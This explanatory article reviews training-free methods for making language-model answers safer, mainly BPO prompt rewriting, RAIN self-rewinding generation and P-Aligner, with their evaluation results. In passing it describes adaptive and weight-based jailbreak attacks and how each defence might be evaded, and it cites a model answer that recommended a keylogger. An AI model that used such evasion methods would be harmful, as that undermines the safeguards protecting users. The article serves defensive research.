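# Prompt rewriting and self-rewinding generation for safer language-model responses

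## What can be changed about a model's answers without retraining it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn one into a chat assistant by training it on a vast amount of writing, then training it further to answer requests helpfully and decline dangerous ones. The model still gives some harmful answers after this second stage.

Prompt rewriting and self-rewinding generation are two ways of reducing a model's harmful answers without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. In prompt rewriting, a separate model called the prompt rewriter rewords the user's request before passing it to the target model, the one whose answers are to become safer. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such a rewriter in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO). In self-rewinding generation, the target model judges its own text as it writes, and goes back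 to replace what it finds harmful. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference).

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

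p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In this procedure, the model cannot change a token once it has produced it, as Li and colleagues point out, and every later token depends on it, so an early mistake spreads. If an answer to a dangerous request opens with "Sure, here is", the most probable continuation is the requested content, because that is what usually follows such an opening in human writing.

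Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency autoregressive consistency. They measured it in two base models (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, before any safety training). They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with one refusal and one harmful response, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each successive token. For both refusals and harmful responses, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and settled at a much higher level. The measured values fall well short of their formal definition, which requires the next token to be all but certain past some position. Lyu and colleagues argue that a probability around 0.5 is already high in open-ended prose, where many wordings would do equally well, and they present the result as a softer version of the definition.

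So a refusal, once begun, sustains itself just as a harmful answer does. This helps explain why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the output, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) documented. That paper also found that a model without safety training becomes nearly as safe as a trained one when it is made to begin with a stock refusal. Lyu and colleagues attribute the concentration on early tokens to the way training adjusts the weights, which is in proportion to how much the predicted probabilities can still move. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is already close to certain, so training on it changes the weights very little. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that people put the refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too.

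A trained model's safety therefore depends largely on a few tokens, and little else keeps the response safe if those tokens go wrong. A rewriter changes the prompt that the tokens depend on, while rewinding lets the model discard them after generating them.

### What preference training does, and reasons to do without it

Developers usually make a model's answers safer by changing its weights using preference data, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train the model to imitate good answers. They then use the preference data to train a reward model that scores responses, and finally adjust the first model so that its responses score higher. Li and colleagues count four models or model components that must run together in this last stage, each with billions of parameters.

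Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. For a prompt x with better response r and worse response h, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log( p(r | x) / p₀(r | x) ) − log( p(h | x) / p₀(h | x) ) ] )

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is the model it started as. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far p may move from p₀. The quantity falls when the better response becomes more probable, relative to the worse one, than it was under p₀.

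Papers most often cite cost as the reason to avoid retraining. The cost grows with the size of the model and recurs for each new model, as *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) notes, and changing the weights can overwrite things the model knew. The cost argument has weakened somewhat because developers can now train adapters, which are small add-ons, in place of the full model. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that adapters reduce the computation a good deal, but adapters still require training data and access to the model's weights.

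Limited access is the harder obstacle to retraining. Most leading models are available only through an interface that takes prompts and returns text. In *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) say this rules out any method that requires access to weights or token probabilities. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can retrain it only if the provider sells retraining as a service, and then only on the provider's terms.

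Rules also change after a model goes into use. A platform may tighten its policy on medical advice, or open in a country with different laws. Pan and colleagues list the ability to switch objectives without retraining among the main advantages of leaving the weights unchanged. RAIN defines harm through a written question that the model answers about its own text, so an operator can change the rule by editing a sentence. A trained rewriter learns its standard from its training data, so a new rule may require retraining it, though it is usually much smaller than the target model.

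### Where one can step in

With the weights fixed, there remain three places to intervene, and they make very different demands on whoever runs the defence.

| Point of intervention | What a method can do there | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, before generation | Reword it, add instructions, or block it | Black-box: send prompts, read replies |
| The text, during generation | Shift token probabilities, or discard text and write again | Token probabilities and control of decoding; for some methods, the model's internal activations |
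| The finished answer | Filter it, correct it, or choose among several | Black-box, plus some way of scoring answers |

Decoding, in the middle row, is the step that turns probabilities into chosen tokens. Token-level rewinding needs control of this step because RAIN uses the probability of each candidate stretch of text to decide which one to explore next, and must be able to restart the model from any earlier point in a half-written answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get these probabilities and restart the model this way, but a plain chat interface doesn't allow either.

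The simplest method in the bottom row is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete answers and keeps the one that scores highest. It works through any interface, but it has to generate every rejected answer in full.

Researchers use "black-box" loosely. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) classifies any method that reads token scores as white-box, while Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, have a separate category for black-box access with scores. The stricter sense, in which users can only send and receive text, is the one that matters to customers of a commercial model. With that access, they can use a rewriter but not token-level rewinding.

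### One request, two routes

One of the test prompts that Li and colleagues reproduce is a request for the "best way to hack someone's personal computer". It is borderline because a stalker, a security student or a worried parent could have written it. With ordinary generation, the model recommended a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke, and explained what an intruder could do with the results.

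A rewriter replaces the request before it reaches the target model, perhaps with "How do attackers break into personal computers, and how can an owner guard against them?" The target model then answers the new question, probably at length and usefully. To produce their rewriter's training examples, Cheng and colleagues used instructions to make an unsafe request "completely harmless and safe under the same topic" while preserving the user's intent. The rewriter can do both for the student, but for the stalker it has to choose between them.

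With rewinding, the request reaches the model unchanged. Suppose the first few words of the response lead towards the keylogger. The model then answers a fixed question about whether the response so far is harmful. If the answer is yes, the procedure lowers the score of that text, returns to the earlier point and tries other continuations. It commits to the next few words only after several such trials. In Li and colleagues' example, the resulting response was harmless but would give the student little help. It began "It's best to avoid hacking someone's personal computer" and went on to suggest that a person concerned about someone's security should contact them and offer advice.

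Prompt rewriting and self-rewinding also fail differently. If the rewriter misreads a request, the user gets a good answer to a question they did not ask. A self-rewinding model that wrongly judges its own text to be safe leaves harmful content, such as a keylogger, in the response.

### Counting harm

The harmlessness rate is the share of answers judged not harmful. There is no answer key for harm, so experimenters usually have another language model, the judge model, assess the answers. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 and compared its judgments with those of ten people on one model's answers. GPT-4's rates were less than two percentage points above the human ones, both with RAIN and without it. This is reassuring about the averages, but GPT-4 and the people could still have disagreed about particular answers. A model that refuses everything would also score 100%, so the rate means little without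 a measure of helpfulness or of over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests because they look harmful.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, and it depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that put the request in a language with little training data. Keyword matching gave a mean success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model following a detailed scoring guide gave 2.7%. Presumably the keyword method counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including garbled replies in another language.

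String matching can also miss successful attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which it found no successes on any model, while another judge put the rate for the same attack as high as 43% on GPT models. In a second case, the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%. The number of attempts matters too, since Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated sampling can produce a harmful answer after an initial refusal. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hardly comparable. Comparisons are much safer within one experiment that uses the same judge and number of attempts throughout.

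The win-rate margin is based on a judge's comparison of two answers to the same prompt, one produced with the method and one without. The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. If the method wins 50% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties the rest, its margin is 20 points. Whether the margin measures safety depends on what the judge is asked to assess. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 judged harmlessness, so a win there is relevant to safety. The GPT-4 instructions used by Cheng and colleagues list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not harm, so a fuller, better organised answer to a dangerous request can beat a vague one.

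People tend to prefer ordinary answers to refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, against 36% for ordinary answers, and only 4% when the opponent was an ordinary answer. Judge models choose refusals more often than people do. In a follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o judge the same comparisons, and ethical refusals won 31%, still below the 46% for ordinary answers.

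Some of this penalty may be deserved, because many of the refused requests may have been harmless. Refusals did better when the request was plainly sensitive. Users' reactions to refusals also vary. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation, and for the others there was no distinguishable effect. Still, a method that replaced harmful answers with refusals could easily lower its win rate while reducing harm, and one that made every answer more thorough could raise its win rate while leaving harm unchanged or increasing it.

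### Static and adaptive attacks

All of these measures also depend on who sends the prompts. Ordinary users sometimes ask for harmful things outright, while attackers craft prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get a harmful answer from a model that would otherwise refuse.

A static attack is prepared without regard to the defence being tested. Examples include a file of old jailbreak prompts and an automatic search run with its usual settings. An adaptive attack targets a particular defence. This definition comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, in which the attacker builds the attack after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker uses everything known about the defence, limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to be able to see and do. If the defenders then change their system, the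 attacker can adapt the attack again.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes an attacker who knows a deployed chatbot's system prompt, filtering rules or detection mechanism and optimises against them. To get past a prompt rewriter, this attacker would need to find wording whose harmful purpose survives the rewriting. With rewinding, they would need to steer the model towards harmful text that the model itself evaluates as harmless.

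An attacker with full access to a model can still ignore its defence, so access does not determine whether an attack is adaptive. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the weights, those who see token probabilities, and those who see only text. Li and colleagues tested RAIN against what they call white-box attacks, in which a program uses the model's weights to find a string of odd-looking tokens that pushes the model to comply when added to a request. The search did not account for rewinding, so the attack was static even though it used the weights. They acknowledge this in a footnote and claim no robustness against adaptive attacks.

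Researchers who study adversarial attacks have long regarded static tests as a minimum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls success against non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. Researchers developed existing attacks against earlier defences, so an attack may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adapted it yet.

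## How does a trained rewriter turn a user's prompt into one the model answers better?

Cheng and colleagues built BPO on the view that many disappointing answers result from prompts that are too vague or badly organised to make clear what the user wants. Their rewriter expands such a prompt into one intended to elicit the kind of answer people prefer. To train it, they needed thousands of prompts paired with improved versions. They created these pairs from preference data, which ranks responses but not prompts.

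### Turning preferences into pairs of prompts

They sampled 15,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, from four public datasets. Hand-written rules removed poor entries, such as very short instructions, and a measure of overlap removed near-duplicates. After a further check on the format of the rewrites, 14,395 pairs remained. All are single requests, not multi-turn conversations.

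| Dataset | Contents | Pairs kept | Did ChatGPT get a safety rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Volunteers' conversations from the OpenAssistant project | 2,940 | Yes |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | 1,961 | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 4,494 | Yes |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Short instructions with answers from GPT-4 | 5,000 | No |

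ChatGPT received a prompt with both responses and compared the responses for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. It then rewrote the prompt so that a model would be more likely to produce something like the better response.

In an invented example, the prompt is "tips for sleeping better". The worse response lists ten tips without explanation, and the better one gives four and explains why each works. ChatGPT might infer that the explanations made the difference and rewrite the prompt as "Suggest a few ways to sleep better and explain why each one works."

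The rules also barred ChatGPT from answering the prompt, dropping information from it, or copying detailed requirements into it from the better response. Without the last rule, many rewrites would have contained details that nobody could guess from the original prompt, and a rewriter trained on them would have learned to make details up.

Two further rules were to make an unsafe prompt harmless without changing its topic and to keep the user's intent. These conflict when a request is dangerous, as with the question about hacking a computer. In another invented example, someone asks how to read a partner's messages without being noticed. "How can couples talk about privacy and trust?" is harmless and stays roughly on the topic, but it abandons what the user wanted. "How does phone monitoring software work?" stays closer to the intent but is less safe. The rules didn't rank safety against intent,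 so ChatGPT had to decide case by case, and the rewriter learned from its decisions.

Other features of the data favour intent over safety. The instructions for comparing responses gave "high priority" to correctness, defined partly as following the user's instruction. The Alpaca-GPT4 version of these instructions, used for more than a third of the pairs, listed harmlessness among the points to compare but had no rule about unsafe prompts. In Chatbot Arena, users' votes decided which response was better, and Pasch found that refusals rarely win there. So for some dangerous prompts, ChatGPT probably had to aim for the response that complied.

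### Training the rewriter

The rewriter itself is Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues trained it to produce ChatGPT's rewrite when given the original prompt. For one pair, training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log P(xₜ | X, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here X is the original prompt, x₁ to x_N are the tokens of ChatGPT's rewrite, and P is the probability the rewriter assigns to each token, given the original prompt and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training therefore mostly raises the probabilities that were low. Dividing by N stops long rewrites from counting more than short ones.

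This formula includes neither response. The rewriter sees only the prompt, in both training and use, so it must learn from thousands of examples what people tend to like, such as reasons, structure and wider coverage. The formula also doesn't measure whether the target model answers the new prompt better. The rewriter learns to imitate ChatGPT's rewrites, which were filtered only for errors of form. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a check for better answers when training a rival rewriter, MePO. They kept a rewritten prompt only if a judge model scored its answer above the original answer and above a fixed threshold.

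Once trained, the rewriter works with any target model because its only input is the user's text. It generates text with some randomness, so it can rewrite the same prompt differently each time.

### What the rewrites look like

The rewriter's output is ordinary text, so anyone can compare a prompt with its rewrite. Cheng and colleagues examined 500 samples and described four common kinds of edit.

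Some rewrites request an explanation, so a prompt to evaluate (6+2)*(2−2) becomes a prompt to evaluate it step by step. Others elaborate the problem. When a student gives two test results and asks which colleges to apply to, the rewritten prompt requests a concise list of colleges that would suit those results. A third kind adds hints about what to cover. The published rewrite of "Tell Me About Harry Potter" requests a detailed overview of the franchise, including its origins, main characters, magical world and themes. The target model would presumably have covered some of these topics anyway, but the list is likely to make its answer longer and better organised.

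The fourth kind of edit concerns safety, and the published examples range from small additions to complete replacement of the request. When a user asks for a joke about cats and dogs, the rewriter adds a reminder to keep it harmless, which hardly seems necessary. A request to design a drinking game keeps its purpose and gains a call for safety guidelines. But "How to hot wire a car" becomes a question about "important car security measures", which keeps the topic and drops the user's intent. The target model will answer this readily, perhaps with advice on steering locks and alarms, but its answer won't teach a thief how to start the car, or help an owner who has lost the only key to an old one.

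BPO adds a reminder to a risky request or replaces it with a new question, depending on which training examples the request resembles. It has no separate step that classifies a prompt as dangerous, and it cannot refuse.

### Where the rewrites go wrong

The rewriter's errors come from the same kinds of edits as its improvements. One error is over-specifying the request, as when it changed an instruction to open a discussion about "a given topic" into one about the future of artificial intelligence, which the user had not mentioned.

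The rewriter can also contradict the original prompt. In one case, it turned a request for a short essay on the Second World War into a request for a detailed one covering causes, major battles, consequences and the nations involved. Cheng and colleagues trace this error to faulty preference data. Annotators had preferred some responses that ignored a limit in the prompt, ChatGPT then rewrote the prompts to match those responses, and the rewriter learned to override such limits.

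The rewriter can also drop or alter text that the user supplied. One prompt included a passage about dolphins and asked for five facts from it. The rewrite asked for five facts about dolphins but omitted the passage, so the target model would have had to answer from memory. When a prompt asks for a summary, the rewriter alters the passage as well as the instruction, so the user may receive a good summary of a text they did not supply. Cheng and colleagues attribute these errors to the shortage of long prompts in the training data. They say the rewriter has not learned to improve mathematical prompts either.

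The training formula doesn't limit how far a rewrite may move from the original. *POaaS* (2026) describes a later system that rejects any edit that changes too much of the user's wording, caps the growth in length, and returns a prompt unchanged if it already scores well for quality. Limits like these should prevent many of BPO's errors, but they would probably also block the change from hot-wiring to car security, since the two questions share almost no words.

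Cheng and colleagues report that BPO often leaves a good prompt unchanged even without such a limit. They also tested repeated rewriting by feeding BPO's rewrites back into it. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, the win-rate margin over the original prompts grew for four rounds and slipped slightly in the fifth. In an example they describe as cherry-picked, the user asked what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. By the fifth round, the rewriter had added questions about casualties, "the likelihood of the Holocaust" and a chain of events in which the Holocaust might have been prevented. These additions encourage a longer answer, but the last ones make little historical sense and go beyond what the user asked.

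### How often judges preferred the new answers

Cheng and colleagues tested whether rewriting helps by having each target model answer 732 prompts twice, once as written and once as rewritten. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in random order. The prompts included 80 varied, mostly open-ended questions from Vicuna Eval, 252 instructions from Self-Instruct Eval that experts modelled on real uses, 200 human-written tasks from Dolly Eval, and 200 prompts from BPO's own four datasets. These are general requests, so the margins measure general preference rather than harm.

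The table gives the win-rate margin for each set, with the simple average of the four in the last column.

| Target model | Vicuna | Self-Instruct | Dolly | BPO's own | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +28.7 | +13.1 | +26.0 | +20.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-4 | +6.3 | +2.0 | +28.0 | +4.0 | +10.1 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | +37.6 | +9.1 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +12.9 |
| Claude 2 | +20.0 | +10.3 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +8.8 |
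| text-bison (Google) | +40.0 | +15.9 | +14.5 | +11.5 | +20.5 |

Every margin is positive, and a second judge, Claude v1.3, gave consistent results. The gains vary a lot between test sets, though. GPT-4's +10.1 comes mostly from Dolly, where the rewritten prompts won 102 comparisons and lost 46. On the other 532 prompts they won 211 and lost 193, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two Claude models' gains are concentrated on Vicuna instead. Cheng and colleagues suggest that open-ended questions benefit most because rewriting makes the answers more comprehensive.

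A preference for comprehensive answers is also a known weakness of judge models. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) describes a prompt that raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70.16% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a judge model. The paper links such gains to the amount of information in an answer. The prompt for BPO's judge included an instruction to ignore length. But a rewriter that repeatedly adds requests for details, reasons and examples will lead to longer answers, and some of the margin may reflect length alone.

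Rewriting helped small and large models about equally. The margins for Meta's Llama-2-chat were +17.4 for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, +18.1 for the 13B and +16.8 for the 70B. When the smaller models answered rewritten prompts and the 70B model answered the originals, the 13B model was 11.9 points ahead of the 70B model and the 7B model was 7.1 points behind it. The wording of a prompt can thus matter a lot to a judge, but rewriting doesn't make the 13B model as good as the 70B one, which improves by a similar amount when it gets rewritten prompts too.

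### Rewriting compared with retraining

Cheng and colleagues also compared BPO with DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which both change the model's weights. Developers commonly use PPO in the last stage of RLHF. The target models were two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model.

| Comparison | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BPO against the original model | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
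| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| BPO and PPO together against PPO alone | +14.8 | +12.3 |
| BPO and DPO together against DPO alone | +12.8 | +11.2 |
| BPO and DPO together against the original model | +29.1 | +32.9 |

BPO clearly beat PPO, but its result against DPO was closer to a tie. According to the paper's abstract, BPO can outperform DPO too, but that depends on how the results are averaged. The figures of +0.2 and +0.9 give Vicuna Eval's 80 questions the same weight as Self-Instruct's 252. If every prompt counts equally, BPO lost slightly more comparisons with DPO than it won, with 324 wins and 342 losses on the smaller model and 330 wins and 337 losses on the larger. A tie is still a good result for a method that does not change the target model.

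Adding BPO to a model already trained with DPO gained another 11 to 13 points, so the two methods seem to improve different things, and an operator can use both.

Rewritten prompts can also improve training data. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and had an OpenAI model answer them. A 13B Llama model trained on the new answers beat one trained on the old answers by 53.8 points. Training on only 1,000 of the new examples still gave a 36.5-point lead over training on the full original set.

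### What the preference data adds

A simpler approach is to ask a capable model to improve each prompt, without preference data or training. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo do this for its own prompts, the average margin over the originals was only +4.6, against +22.0 for BPO. The simple approach did almost as well as BPO on Vicuna Eval, at +26.3. The difference came largely from Self-Instruct Eval, where it made the answers worse (−18.7). Expanding an open question is fairly safe, but practical instructions often have definite requirements, and a rewriter not trained on human preferences may spoil them.

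Cheng and colleagues conclude that the preference data explains BPO's advantage. But their comparison also varies training, because BPO was trained to rewrite prompts and the alternative model was only instructed to. A cleaner test would train the same Llama model on rewrites that ChatGPT made without seeing any responses.

Zhu and colleagues made a related comparison using four target models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five reasoning benchmarks, where answers are right or wrong and style matters little. BPO raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points, while letting each model rewrite its own prompts raised it by 1.3 to 2.7 points. On three of the four models, the gain from self-rewriting was at least about two thirds of BPO's. Preference training seems to add less when the goal is a correct answer than when it is an answer that a judge likes.

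### One prompt for each request, or one for each task

Before BPO, most automatic methods searched for a single good instruction for a whole task. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, OPRO. It gives a language model a few examples of the task and a list of earlier instructions with the accuracy each achieved. The model proposes up to eight new instructions, and OPRO tests them on a training set, adds them to the list, and repeats the cycle. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best instruction it found was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the problems, compared with 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step." and 34.0% with no instruction.

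*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) writes this kind of search as

P* = argmax_P E[ R( M(P ⊕ x), y ) ]

M is the target model, x is one input from the task, and y is its correct answer. The sign ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and R scores the model's output. The search looks for the one instruction P with the highest average score over all inputs. A rewriter replaces P ⊕ x with F(x), a new prompt for each input. According to the paper, a fixed instruction cannot adapt to individual inputs and suits only one model, so the search must be repeated for every new target.

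Cheng and colleagues compared BPO and OPRO on Dolly's eight categories of task, such as summarisation and general questions. OPRO used 200 examples per category and 200 rounds of search, while BPO was not trained on any Dolly data. GPT-4 compared the answers to 50 other examples per category with reference answers and scored them from 1 to 10. BPO improved the scores in most categories, while OPRO lowered them in more than half and had a negative effect on average.

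The instructions that OPRO found help explain why. For summarisation, one of its final instructions was "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?" It presumably scored well because some of the training examples described techniques, but it makes no sense for a biography or a news report. Requests in a category like general questions have even less in common, so a sentence that helps with one may mislead the model on another. BPO can add a request for a plot outline to one prompt and a request for a comparison of licences to the next.

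The test did not suit OPRO, which Yang and colleagues designed for tasks where every input has the same form and a program can check the answer. On such tasks BPO loses its advantage. On GSM8K, Zhu and colleagues tested three other methods that search for a fixed instruction. With Llama-2-7B-chat as the target, the fixed instructions reached 20.9% to 23.0% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for BPO. With Tulu-2-7B, the best fixed instruction and BPO both reached about 32%. MePO, which also rewrites each prompt, scored higher than all of them on both models, at 25.3% and 35.2%. Rewriting each prompt can therefore outperform a fixed instruction on uniform tasks too, but only with a better rewriter than BPO.

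### Later tests on other models

Papers on later rewriters, such as *P-Aligner* (2025), commonly retest BPO as the baseline, with less favourable results. Many of the groups behind these papers had a competing system to promote, which is a reason for some caution, though the comparison between BPO and unrewritten prompts does not depend on how good the competitor is.

*PAS* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested BPO on six models, most of them newer than those in the original tests. BPO raised the average score across three benchmarks, all scored by judge models, by 1.91 points. Two models scored slightly lower with BPO than without it, GPT-3.5-turbo (−0.32) and Qwen2-72B (−1.46). The drop for GPT-3.5-turbo is surprising because BPO's earlier win-rate margin on that model was +22.0, although the two figures are not on the same scale, since the *PAS* benchmarks compare each answer with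 one from a fixed reference model.

In their results, BPO raised GPT-4-turbo's AlpacaEval score from 46.12 to 54.65, but only from 55.02 to 55.28 on the version of the benchmark that corrects for answer length. Across all six models, the correction cut BPO's average gain from about 4 points to about 2. Answer length therefore seems to explain nearly all of the improvement for GPT-4-turbo and around half of it overall.

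The choice of target model also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that BPO beat a competing rewriter, FIPO, on Llama-2-7B, which is from the same model family as BPO, but lost to FIPO on the three other targets. BPO can run with any target model, but it may work better with models that resemble it.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, tested BPO on much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using two classification tasks, a summarisation task and a sentence-simplification task. Five rounds of BPO changed each of the eight scores by less than one point, and three of them fell. The rewriter seems to have worked on only one instruction per task, which would leave its main strength unused.

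Zhou and colleagues suspect that large models already understand plain instructions and so gain little from better wording. Using another prompt-search method, EvoPrompt, they measured gains on a sentiment task of 12% for a 7B model, 5.9% for a 72B model and 1.1% for the 671B DeepSeek V3. BPO's results show no such decline between the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2. The two findings may be compatible because the tasks differ. A classification task has one right answer, which a strong model often finds without help, but a judge comparing two open-ended answers can nearly always prefer the one with more content.

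## How do later rewriters search for better prompts, and how far can rewriting go?

BPO's rewriter was trained to imitate ChatGPT's edits, without checking whether the rewritten prompts led to better answers. Feifan Song and colleagues at Peking University added that check in *P-Aligner*, a rewriter they released in August 2025. They generated many rewrites of each training prompt, scored the answers to each one, and trained a small model to produce rewrites like those whose answers scored well.

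### A fixed list of edits

Song and colleagues argue that BPO's gains are limited because its training data doesn't define what makes a prompt better. They list ten permitted edits, which they call principles.

| Domain | Permitted edits |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Open with a request for a respectful, ethical answer; add an instruction to decline content that is offensive or violates privacy |
| Helpfulness | Make the request clearer; add background detail; make the tone more polite and friendly |
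| Honesty | Ask for objective facts |
| Coding | Ask the model to consider common bugs and edge cases; add step-by-step debugging advice |
| Mathematics | Add hints or examples; ask the model to verify its answer |

P-Aligner's helpfulness edits apply to every kind of prompt. Its two harmlessness edits only add text, so a request to hot-wire a car would presumably stay in the prompt, followed by an instruction to answer ethically or decline. The target model would still have to handle the dangerous part. BPO replaced that request with a question about car security.

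*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examined about 20,000 records from real optimisation runs and found that the same type of edit affects different groups of tasks differently. A list of edits therefore does not show which one will help a given prompt, so Song and colleagues tested each edit on each prompt.

### Searching through successive rewrites

The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play board games. It explores a tree of possible moves and returns most often to the branches that have scored well so far. The original prompt is the root of the tree, and each move applies one principle. Every node is a complete prompt, so the search can score it immediately, whereas a game program usually has to finish the game first.

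At each step, the search picks a prompt in the tree, and GPT-4 rewrites it using a principle not yet tried there. Llama-3.1-8B writes three answers to the new prompt, and a public reward model scores them. The prompt's reward is the average score:

r(x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ R(x₀, yⱼ)

Here x₀ is the original prompt, x′ is the rewrite, y₁ to yₙ are the answers to x′, and R is the reward model. R scores each answer as a reply to x₀, so a rewrite that drifts away from the original question should score poorly because its answers no longer fit what the user asked.

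The value of a node N combines its own reward with the values of the k rewrites made from it:

Q(N) = [ r(N) + Q(N₁) + … + Q(Nₖ) ] / (1 + k)

On its way down the tree, the search moves from N to whichever of these rewrites has the largest

Q(Nᵢ) + c √( ln V(N) / V(Nᵢ) )

V is the number of visits. The first term favours rewrites that have led to good answers, and the second favours those the search has rarely visited. The constant c, which Song and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the balance between them.

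Take an invented example with only two principles, adding detail and improving the tone. The original prompt, "tips for sleeping better", has a reward of 0.10. Adding detail gives prompt A, whose answers score 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, so its reward is 0.13. Improving the tone gives prompt B, with a reward of 0.11. Adding more detail to A gives A1, with a reward of 0.17, and this raises the value of A to (0.13 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.15. The search has now visited the root three times, A twice and B once, so the selection scores are

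A: 0.15 + 0.1 × √(ln 3 / 2) ≈ 0.224

B: 0.11 + 0.1 × √(ln 3 / 1) ≈ 0.215

The search returns to A. Suppose improving A's tone produces A2, which gets a reward of only 0.08. A's value falls to about 0.127 and its selection score to 0.195. B's score rises to 0.228 because the search visited A instead, so the next rewrite starts from B.

Each search ran for at most 20 steps. Song and colleagues kept the rewrites with the highest reward (A1 in the example) and the lowest (A2) from each finished tree. They did this for 10,000 prompts and called the resulting dataset UltraPrompt. About half the prompts came from general conversations, a fifth from coding, and 1,500 from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The team trained a 3B Llama model on UltraPrompt with DPO, using the best rewrite as the preferred output and the worst as the rejected one. The trained model rewrites a prompt in one pass, without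 any search.

Each reward in this procedure is based on only three answers, so the winning rewrite in a tree probably scored well partly by luck. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) saw the kind of shortfall that such luck can cause in a different optimiser, whose prompts gained 7.9 points on validation questions but 5.2 on held-out tests. P-Aligner learns from 10,000 trees, which should average out much of the luck.

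### What the search adds

Song and colleagues compared P-Aligner with BPO on the four prompt sets that Cheng and colleagues used. A judge compared each answer with GPT-4o's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, averaged over the four sets.

| Target model | Original prompts | BPO | P-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.5 | 22.5 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-2-SimPO | 62.0 | 67.4 | 77.4 |
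| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 | 4.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with best-of-N | 2.0 | 6.4 | 31.6 |

P-Aligner leads BPO by about 35 points on GPT-4-turbo across four benchmarks. The paper's headline figure is 28.35, presumably because it includes a fifth benchmark, ArenaHard, where both rewriters helped less. Song and colleagues suggest that ArenaHard's prompts are already specific and clear, which leaves less to improve.

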